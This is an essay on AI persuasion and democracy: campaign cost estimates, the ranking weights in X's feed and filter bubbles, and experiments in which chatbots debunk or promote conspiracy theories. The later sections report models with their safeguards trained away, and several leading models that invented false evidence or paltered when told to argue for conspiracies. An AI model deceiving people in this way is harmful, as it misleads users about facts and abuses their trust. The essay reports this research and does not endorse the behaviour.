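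In an earlier opinion piece, *AI is persuasive, but that's not the real problem for democracy*, Simon also predicts that people will learn to discount what chatbots tell them, as they already discount politicians and news outlets they distrust. Early evidence doesn't show people doing this merely because the speaker is a machine. Chen and colleagues found that a chatbot that admitted to being an AI was as persuasive as one that posed as a human. People might still become warier of a chatbot they knew a rival party had paid for. Simon worries more that governments and news media will lose people's trust by using AI carelessly, whether or not AI changes any votes. He and Sacha Altay had already argued in *Don't Panic (Yet)* (2025) that AI's predicted effects on the 2024 elections did not appear.

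### Reach multiplied by effect

The sceptics' argument comes down to a multiplication:

average shift in a population = reach × average effect on those reached

In an invented election with a million eligible voters, a campaign can choose between an advert and a chatbot. The effect of each is the percentage of people it reaches who change their vote.

| Method | Reach | Effect on those reached | Average shift | Votes gained |
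|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advert | 70% | 0.1 points | 0.07 points | 700 |
| Chatbot | 1% | 5 points | 0.05 points | 500 |
| Chatbot, twice as persuasive | 1% | 10 points | 0.10 points | 1,000 |
| Chatbot, ten times the reach | 10% | 5 points | 0.50 points | 5,000 |

The chatbot is 50 times as persuasive as the advert and still wins fewer votes. Doubling its skill would win it as many extra votes as doubling its reach. But a chatbot that reaches 1% of voters has far more room to gain from reach than from skill, because it can't win over more people than it talks to, and its reach could in principle rise a hundredfold.

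The relevant effect is the one on people who actually take part. Volunteers for a political chat may be easier to persuade than average, or they may be partisans who have already made up their minds. For an election, only the effect that remains on polling day matters, so a shift that has faded by half by then counts half as much.

In a 2025 study, Chen and colleagues measured reach directly by buying adverts on Meta's platforms that invited people to talk to a chatbot. One version offered $1 for doing so. Of the 8,253 people who saw the $1 offer, 73 (0.9%) wrote at least two messages. If each conversation had a 5-point effect, the average shift among everyone who saw the offer would be 0.044 points, slightly less than the 0.05 points the team assumed for an ordinary YouTube advert.

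### The cost of a persuaded voter

For a campaign, the cost of changing one mind is the cost of reaching one person divided by the chance of persuading that person. The team based its estimates on an experiment that measured support for lower college fees for illegal immigrants. A conversation with a chatbot and a three-minute video of a teacher each raised support by about 13 percentage points at first. About 5 points of that increase remained five weeks later, and the team used this smaller figure.

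People watch adverts less carefully at home than in a survey, so the researchers asked 12 academics and campaign professionals how much of a survey effect would remain in YouTube adverts that viewers cannot skip. The median answer was 14%, and the lowest was 1%. The researchers used the lowest, partly because real campaigns have often had minimal effects. That reduced the advert's effect from 5 percentage points to 0.05, or one viewer in 2,000. At $50 per 1,000 views, the 2,000 views needed to persuade one person cost $100.

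For the chatbot, they tried three ways of finding people to talk to it:

| Method | Cost per person reached | Assumed effect | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube advert | $0.05 | 0.05 points | $100 |
| Chatbot, through a paid survey site | $2.39 | 5 points | $48 |
| Chatbot, through Meta adverts offering $1 | $2.64 | 5 points | $53 |
| Chatbot, through Meta adverts without payment | $3.68 | 5 points | $74 |

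The upper figure is $75 in the later journal version, as Simon cites it.

The comparison depends heavily on the team's choice to cut the advert's effect to a hundredth of what the survey found and not cut the chatbot's at all. Some difference is reasonable, because people can ignore an advert while it plays but cannot hold a conversation without paying some attention. Still, the researchers noticed that people from the survey site seemed easier to persuade or more willing to engage than people who came through Meta. If the chatbot lost between a quarter and a half of its effect in real use, depending on the recruitment method, its cost per persuaded voter would also reach $100. If adverts kept 14% of their effect, as the median expert expected, they would cost about $7 per persuaded voter, far less than any of the chatbot options.

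The word "voter" is also imprecise, because the experiment measured support for a policy, and Kalla and Broockman's results suggest that votes for candidates are much harder to change. The estimates don't establish that either method is cheaper, but they do show that most of the chatbot's cost goes on finding someone to talk to. Running the model accounted for only about 5 cents of the $3.68.

The team considered scale a bigger problem than price. The survey site had about 110,000 active users in the United States, so persuading 5% of them would yield 5,500 votes. Showing the $1 offer to 130 million Americans might yield 57,000. A month of YouTube adverts could reach 42 million people and yield 21,000 even at the pessimistic 1%, or about 294,000 at 14%.

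### Close elections, falling costs and growing use

Small shifts can still decide an election. George W. Bush won Florida in 2000, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes out of nearly six million. A net gain of 0.05 percentage points would have been about 3,000 votes. Coppock and colleagues note that they measured the effect of one extra advert, and that the effects of a whole campaign could add up to the difference between winning and losing. Hewitt and colleagues (2024) add that campaigns find it hard to guess which adverts will persuade, so they gain the most if they can afford to test adverts and then show the best ones widely. A chatbot would be easier to test and revise than a television advert, but opponents can use chatbots too, and the outcome depends on the difference between the two sides.

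Costs could also fall. Cheaper computing would barely help, because almost all the money goes on recruitment, but more persuasive models would help more. The newer models that Chen and colleagues tested in 2026 initially raised support for the college-fees policy by 20.3 points, compared with about 13 for the older ones. If the same share of the effect lasted five weeks as with the older models, the cost per persuaded voter would fall by about a third, to between $31 and $47.

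People increasingly go to chatbots of their own accord, which is the strongest reply to the sceptics' case. Chen and colleagues cite an estimate of 121 million daily users across six leading chatbot services in March 2025, and expect the risk to grow as use grows. Someone already talking to a chatbot costs nothing to recruit, so at 5 cents a conversation and a 5-point effect, each persuaded voter would cost $1.

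An outside campaign could not get that price, because it would still have to attract people to its own chatbot. The company that runs a popular chatbot could, and so could anyone who took control of it. Chen and colleagues (2026) warn that such attackers could use people's reliance on AI for political information to run persuasion campaigns quickly and on a large scale. The $1 figure assumes, however, that a political aside in a conversation about something else persuades as well as an open debate. In the eight-week experiment on universal basic income, the aside had less than a tenth of the effect.

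## The view that feed ranking shapes opinion by choosing what people see

Social networks do not have to recruit an audience, because people open their feeds on their own. The average user of X (formerly Twitter) sees 20 to 30 posts a day in the main feed, according to Social Media Today, or roughly 9,000 a year. X's software picks these from a far larger supply. People who think selection matters more than argument point out that a ranking system reaches everyone who uses the service and also affects which persuaders people see. The unflagged vaccine posts on Facebook mattered more than the false ones because they reached more people.

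### Sunstein and Pariser

The argument is older than ranked feeds. In *Republic.com* (2001), the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein discussed the "Daily Me", the technologist Nicholas Negroponte's name for a newspaper that each reader would design. Sunstein argued that in a democracy, people should come across material they would not have chosen, including views they dislike, and most citizens should share some experiences so that they have common problems to discuss. He argued that perfect filtering would remove both. General newspapers and broadcasters had provided them, partly by accident.

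Sunstein's account of how narrowing what people see changes their opinions relies on group polarization, the tendency of like-minded people to become more extreme when they talk to one another. This happens because they hear mostly one side's arguments and want to fit in. Sunstein, David Schkade and Reid Hastie tested this in 2005 with 63 people from two Colorado cities. After discussing climate change, affirmative action and same-sex civil unions, groups from liberal Boulder had become more liberal and groups from conservative Colorado Springs more conservative. However, the participants talked face to face, which is a much stronger form of contact than scrolling past a post.

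Sunstein worried mainly about people who filter for themselves, while Eli Pariser placed the responsibility on companies. He argued that someone who buys a partisan newspaper knows its slant, but users of a personalized service have not chosen the filter and cannot see how it works. In 2010, during the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, he asked two friends to search Google for "BP". One got news of the spill and the other got investment information. Two searches are too few to show how common such differences were. Pariser also described a loop in which people's clicks determine what they see, and what they see then shapes what they click. This is a claim about how ranking systems work, and much of it can now be checked against published code.

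### How X ranks a feed

X publishes the code for its "For You" feed, which people see by default when they open the app. According to its documentation (X, 2026), candidate posts come from a store of recent posts by accounts the user follows and from a search of the whole network. For the search, a model turns the user's history and every post into lists of numbers and retrieves the posts that best match the user. The software then removes duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen and anything from muted or blocked accounts. A few thousand candidates enter this process, according to the blog post *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, which is based on an AI-assisted reading of the August 2026 code.

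Another model then estimates how likely the user is to like each post, reply to it, repost it, follow its author, mute the author or report it. It also estimates how many seconds the user will look at the post. According to the blog post, there are about 60 such predictions, all based on the user's past behaviour. X's list of predicted actions includes nothing about whether a post is true or which political side it takes.

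The software combines the predictions into a score:

score = sum of (weight × predicted probability of each action)

X added its working weights to the public code in August. Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, an article on the Russian site SecurityLab, lists them:

| Predicted action | Weight |
|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 |
| Repost | 1 |
| Follow the author | 4 |
| Reply | 5 |
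| Copy the link to share it | 20 |
| Mark as "not interested" | −43.2 |
| Mute the author | −58.8 |
| Report the post | −234 |

Suppose a user has a 10% chance of liking a friend's holiday photo and a 0.2% chance of replying. The photo scores 0.05 + 0.01 = 0.06. A provocative political post with a 4% chance of a like and a 2% chance of a reply scores 0.02 + 0.10 = 0.12, twice the photo's score. An angry reply counts the same as a friendly one. But a 0.2% chance that the user will mark the political post "not interested" lowers its score by 0.086 to 0.034, below the photo's.

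The weights multiply the chance that a given viewer will act, not the number of people who already have. Some X users misread this when the weights appeared, and claimed that one report cancels 468 likes. Reports are on average more than a thousand times rarer than likes, so a small weight on reports would have no visible effect.

The software then makes several adjustments. A second post by the same author keeps 62.5% of its score, a third keeps 43.75%, and later ones never keep less than 25%. Posts from accounts the user does not follow keep 75%. The software also separates posts that are too similar. It selects 50 posts and shows 35, which leaves spares in case a final check removes some for spam or violence. The user's response is added to the history used for the next set of predictions.

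### Language models in ranking

The predicting model is a transformer, the type of neural network behind chatbots. X adapted its code from Grok-1, a language model released by the AI company xAI, but trains the model to predict actions instead of words. X also uses AI to label posts as spam or by category. Some of these labels now mark posts that fish for replies, according to *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a post by the user Mick about the code as of around the start of December 2026. Such posts are supposed to lose the points for predicted replies, but Mick could not confirm that X had switched the penalty on.

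Some newer recommendation systems work more like language models. They represent each item as a short sequence of codes and generate a recommendation one code at a time, much as a chatbot generates a sentence. OneRec, from the Chinese video company Kuaishou, is one example. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026) say in *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?* that companies already use such systems on a large scale.

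Published code still leaves a good deal unknown, partly because X keeps changing the weights. Mick reports that the weight for a like had risen to 0.708 and the weight for "not interested" had moved to −55.72. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* (2026) reported that Musk, X's owner, said in October that the company was developing models that better predict viewing time and whether people finish reading.

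The political effects may come from the trained model rather than from anything written into the code. In Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, the computational social scientist Gregor Wiedemann argues that Musk no longer needs programmers to write in a political preference, because populist and right-wing accounts attract a disproportionate share of reactions and a model trained on reactions will favour them anyway. Wiedemann wrote this in January, before X published its weights. The weights do not settle the matter, because they show how much a predicted reply counts in the ranking but not whose posts the model predicts people will reply to.

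### How a mild preference fills a page

A simple example shows why ranking can exaggerate a preference. A user clicks on 6% of the political posts they agree with and 4% of those they disagree with. The page has ten slots to fill from 100 candidate posts, 50 from each side. For simplicity, each post's score is its predicted chance of a click.

If the software chose posts at random, the page would have about five from each side, and 60% of the user's clicks would go to agreeable posts. If it ranks by score, every agreeable post gets 6 and every other post gets 4, so agreeable posts take all ten slots even though the user prefers them only 60 to 40. The platform gains very little, because expected clicks rise only from 0.5 to 0.6 per page, or one extra click every ten pages.

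Real posts also differ in ways unrelated to politics, such as how funny or well written they are. The table adds this variation, then two diversity rules. The figures for varying appeal assume that appeal follows a bell curve with the same spread on both sides.

| How the software fills the page | Agreeable posts out of ten |
|---|---|
| At random | 5 on average |
| By score | 10 |
| By score, when appeal varies with a standard deviation of 1 point | about 9.9 |
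| By score, when appeal varies with a standard deviation of 2 points | about 8.7 |
| By score, with at most seven posts from either side | 7 |
| By score, with X's author discount and five authors on each side | 5 |
| By score, with X's author discount and ten or more authors on each side | 10 |

Random errors in the model's predictions would affect the page in the same way as variation in the posts. The more either one outweighs the political preference, the closer the page comes to the even mix of candidate posts. A ranking system that predicts people's political tastes more accurately could therefore produce a more one-sided page.

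The author discount works in the sixth case because a second agreeable post by the same author scores 6 × 0.625 = 3.75, just below the 4 of a first post by someone on the other side. With ten or more agreeable authors, no one has to appear twice, so the discount has no effect. X's discount for unfamiliar accounts doesn't help much either, because an agreeable post from a stranger scores 6 × 0.75 = 4.5, still more than an opposing post from someone the user follows. A rule about authors or topics changes the balance of viewpoints only if authors or topics happen to correlate with viewpoint. A cap on each side's posts changes the balance directly, but it requires the platform to classify posts by their politics.

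The example assumes that the candidate posts are split evenly between the two sides. A user who mostly follows accounts on one side would start with a lopsided pool, and many users see few political posts.

### The feedback loop

Over 100 random pages, the user in the example would click on about 30 agreeable posts and 20 disagreeable ones. Over 100 ranked pages, they would click on about 60 agreeable posts and no disagreeable ones, because they would see none. A system that measured interest by counting clicks would then record a mild preference as a total one.

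A better system would divide clicks by views and still arrive at 6%. But it would learn nothing new about the other side, so early mistakes could last. Suppose the user likes both sides equally and clicks on 5% of posts from each, and the estimates of 6% and 4% were due to chance. As the user views more agreeable posts, the estimate for them falls to 5%. That is still higher than 4%, so the system keeps leaving out the other side's posts and never corrects its estimate for them.

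The usual remedy is exploration, or showing some posts that the score alone would not have selected. X's software can move one little-seen post by an author with fewer than 1,000 followers up to around 15th or 16th place. This helps lesser-known authors get seen, but it doesn't specifically promote opposing views.

Yang and colleagues had a language model play about 4,900 shoppers for office products and 19,400 for toys, based on real Amazon purchase histories. In each of 15 rounds, a recommendation system offered every simulated shopper five products, the shopper chose one, and the researchers retrained the system on the choices. The variety of categories on offer fell in most cases, though generally more slowly with the newer code-generating systems. For toys, OneRec's offers stayed more varied than at the start on one of the two measures of category.

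The simulation shows that this kind of loop can narrow what a system offers without anyone intending it, but it is weak evidence of how much real feeds narrow. The simulated shoppers had to pick something every time, whereas real users can ignore a page or leave. More of the same may also satisfy a taste in toys more easily than an interest in the news.

### Four kinds of narrowing

Exposure can narrow by topic, viewpoint or source. When it narrows by topic, a football fan's feed might gradually come to show only football, which may leave the fan less informed about politics without pushing them to either side. When it narrows by viewpoint, the political posts mostly agree with each other. When it narrows by source, the political posts come from fewer or less varied publishers, for instance from activists instead of news organizations, though the feed can still include both left-wing and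 right-wing posts.

Ranking can also change which accounts people follow, and this effect can persist after the ranking is turned off. X's formula gives more weight to posts that are likely to win their author a new follower. Once the user follows the account, the 25% discount no longer applies to its original posts, and they go through fewer visibility checks. If the author follows the user back, the weight on a predicted reply to the author's original posts rises from 5 to 20. Nature Asia reports that in an experiment on X, people assigned to the ranked feed became more likely to follow conservative activists, while switching from the ranked to the chronological feed had little effect on whom people followed.

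A separate question is whether narrowing happens within one person's feed or between different people's feeds. The two can move independently:

| | People see much the same posts | People see different posts |
|---|---|---|
| **Each feed is varied** | A broad national newspaper | Personal feeds that each include several viewpoints |
| **Each feed is one-sided** | State television | Filter bubbles |

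Sunstein's two requirements, unchosen encounters and shared experience, correspond to the two distinctions. Varied personal feeds would meet only the first requirement, and state television would meet only the second.

Researchers often measure the variety within a feed by its entropy, which is highest when posts are spread evenly across categories. With two viewpoints, an even split has an entropy of 1 bit, an 8–2 split 0.72 and a one-sided page 0. To compare two people's feeds, researchers can divide the number of posts that appear in both by the number that appear in either. Two pages of ten posts with five in common have an overlap of 5 ÷ 15, or 0.33. In the final round of the office-products simulation, average overlap was 0.223 under one conventional system and 0.064 under OneRec. Other measures cover the whole service, such as the share of available items that reach anyone, or how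 unequally viewings are spread among items.

Each measure depends on what the researchers count. Two people may have no posts in common but read the same opinions in different words, so low overlap does not prove that they see different political views. A feed can also score well for variety of topics even if every post takes the same side.

### Whether users do the narrowing themselves

Sceptics reply that ranking mostly reflects users' own choices, since the model only extrapolates from whom they follow and what they click on. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* notes that Twitter's 2023 formula already gave a high weight to negative feedback, so people could improve their feeds by marking what they did not want. X also still offers a feed of only followed accounts. Sceptics therefore regard most one-sided feeds as echo chambers,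 which users create through their own choices, rather than filter bubbles.

The objection explains the direction of the skew but not its size. In the worked example, the user preferred agreeable posts, and the ranking turned that 60–40 preference into a 100–0 split. How often this happens on real platforms depends on how political the candidate posts are, how strong people's preferences are and how much noise there is, none of which can be determined from the code.

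A platform's internal records could largely separate the effects of following, ranking and clicking. Suppose 50% of all political posts on a service agree with a certain user, as do 70% of posts from accounts they follow, 85% of posts on their ranked page and 88% of the posts they click. Following would account for the rise from 50% to 70%, ranking for the rise to 85%, and clicking for the rise to 88%. The platform could also show the user a small random sample of posts to learn what they click on when ranking hasn't determined what they see.

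Experiments can randomly give people either a ranked or a chronological feed while keeping the accounts they follow the same. The difference between the groups measures the short-term effect of ranking, but it misses any earlier effect on whom people followed, since both groups start with the accounts they already follow. To measure that effect, researchers would have to randomly assign new users to one of the feeds when they join and compare the networks they build over months or years. They would also need to measure opinions throughout, because a narrower feed does not by itself prove that anyone's views have changed.

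## The view that AI conversation corrects false beliefs, and whether truth has an advantage

Unlike X's ranking formula, which ignores whether a post is true, a chatbot can answer a false claim with evidence that addresses a person's own reasons for believing it. Optimists about AI persuasion therefore expect people who talk to chatbots to end up with fewer false beliefs. Their argument assumes that chatbots persuade mainly by supplying information, and that true information is easier to find and more convincing than made-up information. Experiments have repeatedly shown that chatbots can correct false beliefs, but they offer much weaker evidence that people find the truth more convincing than falsehoods.

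### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

The optimists' case began with *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024). Many psychologists had explained conspiracy beliefs by the needs they satisfy, such as a need for certainty, and expected evidence to have little effect on them. Costello, Pennycook and Rand suspected that earlier attempts at debunking had used the wrong evidence. Committed believers often know far more about their theory than the sceptics who argue with them. Believers in the same theory may also rely on different facts, so a standard rebuttal can fail to address what convinced them.

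The researchers ran two experiments with 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory. Each participant described the theory and the evidence for it in their own words. The language model GPT-4 Turbo condensed this description into one statement, which the participant rated from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). The model, which had been given the participant's reasons, then argued against the theory for three rounds, or about eight minutes. A control group talked to the model about an unrelated topic.

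In the first experiment, belief fell 16.8 points further in the debunking group than in the control group, with a confidence interval from 13.8 to 19.7. In the second, the difference was 12.3 points. The debunking group in each experiment lost about a fifth of its initial belief. When the researchers followed up with people from the first experiment after ten days and two months, the effect had not measurably faded. It was still 12.7 points under the assumption that everyone who dropped out had returned to their original view.

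Most people became less sure of their theory but did not abandon it. In the first experiment, 27% of the debunking group ended below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2% of the control group, so nearly three-quarters still leaned towards believing or were undecided. The effect was smaller, at 5.8 points, among people who called the theory extremely important to their view of the world, and the interval only just excluded zero (0.3 to 11.4). Belief also fell for theories tied to strong political loyalties, by 10.6 points for fraud in the 2020 US presidential election and by 11.8 for conspiracies about COVID-19.

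### Why the conversations work

These results have several possible explanations besides the evidence the chatbot presented. People might defer to a machine that seems neutral, respond well to a patient listener, or give in to long, fluent replies. Writing out the reasons for a belief can also expose gaps in it, which might lower people's ratings of the belief regardless of what the chatbot wrote.

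Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, removed these possible causes one at a time. In an experiment with 1,290 people, they told some participants that the AI would try to change their minds and presented the exchange to others as a debate. They also told the model to inform instead of persuade, roughly halved the length of its replies, and changed how and when participants rated their belief. None of these changes substantially reduced the effect. In a second experiment, with 903 people, a single message tailored to the participant also worked in place of a conversation. Only telling the model to persuade without evidence or argument substantially weakened the effect.

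The smaller groups in the first experiment had about 130 people each, which was enough to detect a halving of the effect but could miss a smaller reduction. Disclosure or brevity may therefore weaken the effect somewhat. As in other tests that ban facts, the ban may also have made the chatbot clumsy. Still, other evidence supports the view that the effect comes mostly from the content. *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies* (Dolan, 2025) reports an experiment in which debunking succeeded whether or not people thought the AI was human.

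If evidence matters this much, debunking should be harder when little evidence exists. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) tested this within days of the attempt on Donald Trump's life in July 2024 (472 participants) and the murder of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025 (1,042 participants). The chatbot reduced belief by 7.0 and 7.5 points respectively compared with an unrelated conversation, roughly half the effect on older theories. It also reduced belief by 5.6 and 6.5 points more than a list of the known facts did.

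Almost nothing was publicly known about the man who shot at Trump. In conversations about the shooting, the model relied less on facts than it had with older theories. It more often urged caution while so little was known, and more often asked what would count as evidence. So a chatbot can reduce conspiracy beliefs somewhat even without being able to refute them. The comparison with older theories is loose, though, because the studies used different people and models.

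The researchers also looked for lasting changes in how people judged later events and found mixed results. Two months after the first experiment, a second man was caught waiting for Trump with a gun. People who had had the debunking conversation had about half the odds of believing that only a select few would ever know the truth about this second event. After the Kirk experiment, the team asked about a mass shooting at a church in Michigan and found no effect on conspiracy beliefs (−0.5 points, interval −3.3 to 2.4).

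### Election denial, polarization and ordinary research

Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues on Democracy*, tried the method on 1,802 Republicans who believed claims of fraud in the 2020 election. Before the 2024 election, some talked with a chatbot that tailored information to the claim they had described, and others with one that also tailored its argument to their values. Both versions lowered confidence in the claims more than an unrelated conversation or a simple statement that the claim was wrong did. Appealing to values brought no clear benefit, and moral reframing was also disappointing in Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues' comparison of prompts. The most convinced deniers changed most, though their confidence also had the most room to drop.

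Chatbots can also move people towards the political centre. Walter (2025), in *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization*, ran two experiments for ZEW, a German economic research institute. In the first, 811 Americans rated their view on US support for Ukraine on a seven-point scale, then talked for up to six minutes with a chatbot that tried to move them to the middle option. Walter reports that polarization fell by about 20 percentage points compared with a control group, and that some of the effect remained a month later. But the control chatbot was told to validate people's opinions and leave them more confident, so part of the gap could come from the control group becoming more polarized.

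The second experiment, on immigration, compared the chatbot with other participants, who could earn $1 for persuading, and with a page of text that listed the same arguments. Polarization fell by about 10 points in all three groups, with no significant difference between them, so reading the arguments seems to have been enough. However, the experiment had no control group and excluded people who started in the middle, so some of the movement towards the middle may have happened anyway. People enjoyed the chatbot more, but enjoyment did not predict who changed their mind.

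Moderation is also a different goal from accuracy. Keeping aid to Ukraine at its current level is a moderate position, but it is no more accurate than wanting to increase or cut aid. These experiments are evidence that chatbots can calm a disagreement, but they provide little evidence that chatbots leave people better informed.

The UK trials come closer to that, because participants asked their own questions and the main trial used chatbots with standard instructions. In *Conversational AI Increases Political Knowledge as Effectively as Self-Directed Internet Search*, Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025) first surveyed 2,499 people after the July 2024 general election. About a third of chatbot users, equivalent to 13% of eligible voters, said they had used one to look up politics or current affairs. Next, 1,147 people rated true and false statements about climate change, immigration, criminal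 justice and COVID-19 on a seven-point scale. Each then researched two of the four topics with either a search engine or a chatbot (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or a model from the French company Mistral) and rated the statements again.

Agreement with true statements rose by 0.13 points among chatbot users and 0.08 among people who searched. Agreement with false statements fell by 0.18 points among chatbot users and 0.10 among searchers. The changes were small, and the researchers found no reliable difference between the two tools. Chatbot users finished in about 18 minutes and searchers in about 20.

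"As effectively" is slightly stronger than the data support. In the statistical model, research widened the gap between belief in true and false statements by 0.26, and using a chatbot instead of a search engine changed this by 0.02, with an interval from −0.09 to 0.13. The researchers had decided in advance to treat differences of up to 0.05 as negligible, but the interval extends beyond that range in both directions, so chatbots could be about a third less effective than search or about 50% more effective. The trial is still evidence against the fear that chatbots would leave their users worse informed.

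In a further trial with 1,711 people, the team told GPT-4o either to argue for one side of the issue or to support whatever the user already believed. Neither instruction made people worse informed than ordinary GPT-4o did. However, the persuasive chatbot argued for a side chosen at random, so if it moved some people towards false statements and others away from them, the effects would tend to cancel out. The UK AI Security Institute's *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?* concludes that worries about chatbots and elections "may be somewhat exaggerated", but notes that the trials covered one country, one election and short sessions.

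### Arguing for the false side

In the debunking experiments, researchers told the model to argue against a false belief. To test whether truth helped, researchers also had to tell the same model to argue for one. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments that did this with 3,996 Americans. Participants named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and the researchers randomly assigned a chatbot to argue for or against it. Only people who rated their theory between 25 and 75 took part, so everyone's belief could rise or fall. The researchers checked the theories and found that 91% were false and 2% were true.

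The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o that researchers had trained further to remove its safeguards. Its instructions allowed it to invent evidence. It lowered belief by 12.1 points when it argued against the theories and raised it by 13.6 points when it argued for them, a difference well within the margin of error. The ordinary GPT-4o lowered belief by 12.9 points and raised it by 11.9. OpenAI's safeguards made almost no difference, because the model tried to argue for the theory in 97% of conversations.

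Truth had an advantage in producing large changes in belief, which the averages don't show. In the first experiment, 16% of people who heard the case against their theory moved by at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it. Many people came to think that a theory might have some truth to it, while fewer gave one up, but their beliefs changed more.

The third experiment told GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments. The fourth gave permission to invent evidence to four newer models. This is how each model did when its instructions were to argue for the theory:

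| Model | Argued for the theory | Supporting claims rated false | Change in belief (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without safeguards | 97% | 26.5% | +13.6 |
| GPT-4o | 97% | 22.8% | +11.9 |
| GPT-4o, told to be accurate | 85% | 5.9% | +4.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 40.7% | +23.2 |
| Grok 4 | 94% | 82.1% | +20.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | 88.6% | +16.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 21% | 3.6% | −14.0 |

GPT-5.2 argued against the theory in 62.5% of these conversations and refused outright in 15.6%, so people who talked to it became less convinced of the theory. The other three newer models mostly followed their instructions. Claude persuaded people at least as well as Gemini with a much smaller share of false claims, which suggests that persuasion doesn't require many false claims.

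The accuracy instruction cut the false side's effect by roughly two-thirds but left the effect of debunking about the same, at 11.0 points. Part of the reduction came from the 15% of conversations in which the model did not argue for the theory. In many of these, it started with accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory, which lowered belief by an average of 14.4 points. When the model did argue for the theory, its effect was 64% of ordinary GPT-4o's.

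A language model could mislead people with true statements, which is called paltering. For instance, it could mention a suspicious coincidence but leave out the ordinary explanation. In the first two experiments, belief rose by 10.7 and 11.5 points even in the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims, where a fact-checker checking each claim would find few errors.

### Corrections and public posts

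Everyone whose chatbot had argued for a theory then learned that the chatbot might have used false information. A second chatbot, which had the full transcript and the first one's hidden instructions, rebutted the false claims. In the first experiment, this lowered belief by 19.2 points and left people 5.8 points below where they had started. One participant in the second experiment rated their belief that the government controls behaviour with aircraft trails at 49 before the first conversation, 99 after it, and 10 after the correction.

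This is good evidence that the new beliefs were not yet firmly held. It is weaker evidence about misleading chatbots outside an experiment, where a correction might come weeks later or never, and the corrector would have no transcript. Some of the correction may also have come from the admission that the first chatbot had deceived people, rather than from the rebuttal.

The fourth experiment showed the clearest advantage for truth. Participants wrote a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and said how likely they were to share it. After a chatbot argued against the theory, the share of people likely to publish a post supporting it fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the share likely to publish one opposing it rose by 22.2. When the chatbot argued for the theory, the share likely to publish a supporting post rose by only 8.8 points with Claude and 8.5 with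 Grok, and neither increase was clearly distinguishable from chance.

People may be more careful about what they say in public than about what they privately suspect, since a false post can damage their reputation. If they behave this way on real platforms, false beliefs from chatbots would spread less easily than corrections. For ethical reasons nobody published anything, so it is not yet known whether they do.

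### More claims, less accuracy

A chatbot can mislead people even when nobody has told it to lie. The journalist Sarah Kuta reports that in a study by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, the information-heavy chatbots that persuaded best also made the most inaccurate claims. According to Waldron, David Rand suspects that a chatbot pushed to give more and more facts eventually runs out of true ones and starts making some up.

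Lin and colleagues' election chatbots made mostly accurate claims. In all three countries, however, chatbots arguing for right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims than those arguing for their opponents.

Persuasive chatbots can also be very accurate. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports a check of 12,681 claims from 1,448 persuasive conversations on 60 issues. On an accuracy scale from 0 to 100, 95.7% of the claims scored above 50, and about half of the rest scored exactly 50. The lowest accuracy for any issue was 83.5%.

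These chatbots made about nine claims per conversation, compared with 22.5 in the most persuasive conditions that Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tested. That fits Rand's explanation, although the models and issues also differed. It suggests the trade-off between persuasion and accuracy gets worse as a persuader tries to gain the last few points of persuasive effect. A company could probably avoid most of the loss in accuracy by accepting a slightly less persuasive chatbot.

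### Whether listeners notice

Truth would have an advantage if people noticed and discounted false claims, but they seem to do little of either during a conversation. In Costello, Pelrine and colleagues' first experiment, 26.5% of the claims supporting a conspiracy theory were false, compared with 11.8% of the claims against one. Yet participants rated the arguments for the theories as stronger (4.11 out of 5, compared with 3.84) and said they learned more from them. They saw the chatbots arguing for and against the theories as about equally unbiased, and their trust in AI rose more after the misleading conversations.

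Some of this may be a reaction to agreement, because a chatbot that supports a theory someone half believes is more pleasant to talk to than one that disputes it. Invented facts also have the advantage of being new to everyone. But participants had little chance to check the chatbot's claims. The median conversation in that experiment lasted about five minutes and contained around 13 checkable claims about the theory, or one every 25 seconds.

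*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) supports the same conclusion outside conspiracy theories. In its experiment, AI assistants argued for either the right or the wrong answer to a question, and were no more persuasive when they were right. The researchers chose questions so that participants had answered half of them correctly beforehand. After the final conversations, participants were right 47% of the time and much more confident. The experiment was small and could have missed a modest advantage for the truth, but not one as large as the optimists' view requires.

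Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues found that the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. If listeners were screening out false claims, the number of accurate claims should have been the better predictor.

### Who decides what the model argues

Truth has an advantage when a persuader has to stick to the facts. When instructed to be accurate, GPT-4o moved people 11.0 points when arguing against conspiracy theories and 4.6 points when arguing for them. The advantage came from limiting what the model could say, since the participants were much the same as before.

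To see what such a limit is worth, imagine a population of unsure people who each have one conversation, some with a chatbot that corrects them and some with one that misleads them. Average belief stays level when

share corrected × effect of correcting = share misled × effect of misleading

With ordinary GPT-4o, corrections lowered false beliefs by 12.9 points and conversations promoting them raised them by 11.9, so 48% of conversations would have to be corrections to keep false beliefs from growing. With the accuracy instruction, 29% would be enough. Without the instruction, then, the outcome depends almost entirely on which kind of conversation is more common, though this calculation ignores repeated conversations and how effects fade over time.

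An operator who wants accurate answers can add the one-sentence instruction, but one who wants to mislead people will leave it out, so it protects only against carelessness. Protection against malice has to come from the model's training. GPT-5.2 shows that training can provide it, while Claude Opus 4.6, Grok 4 and Gemini 3 Pro show that companies had not made it standard. Training protects less when anyone can download a model and retrain it.

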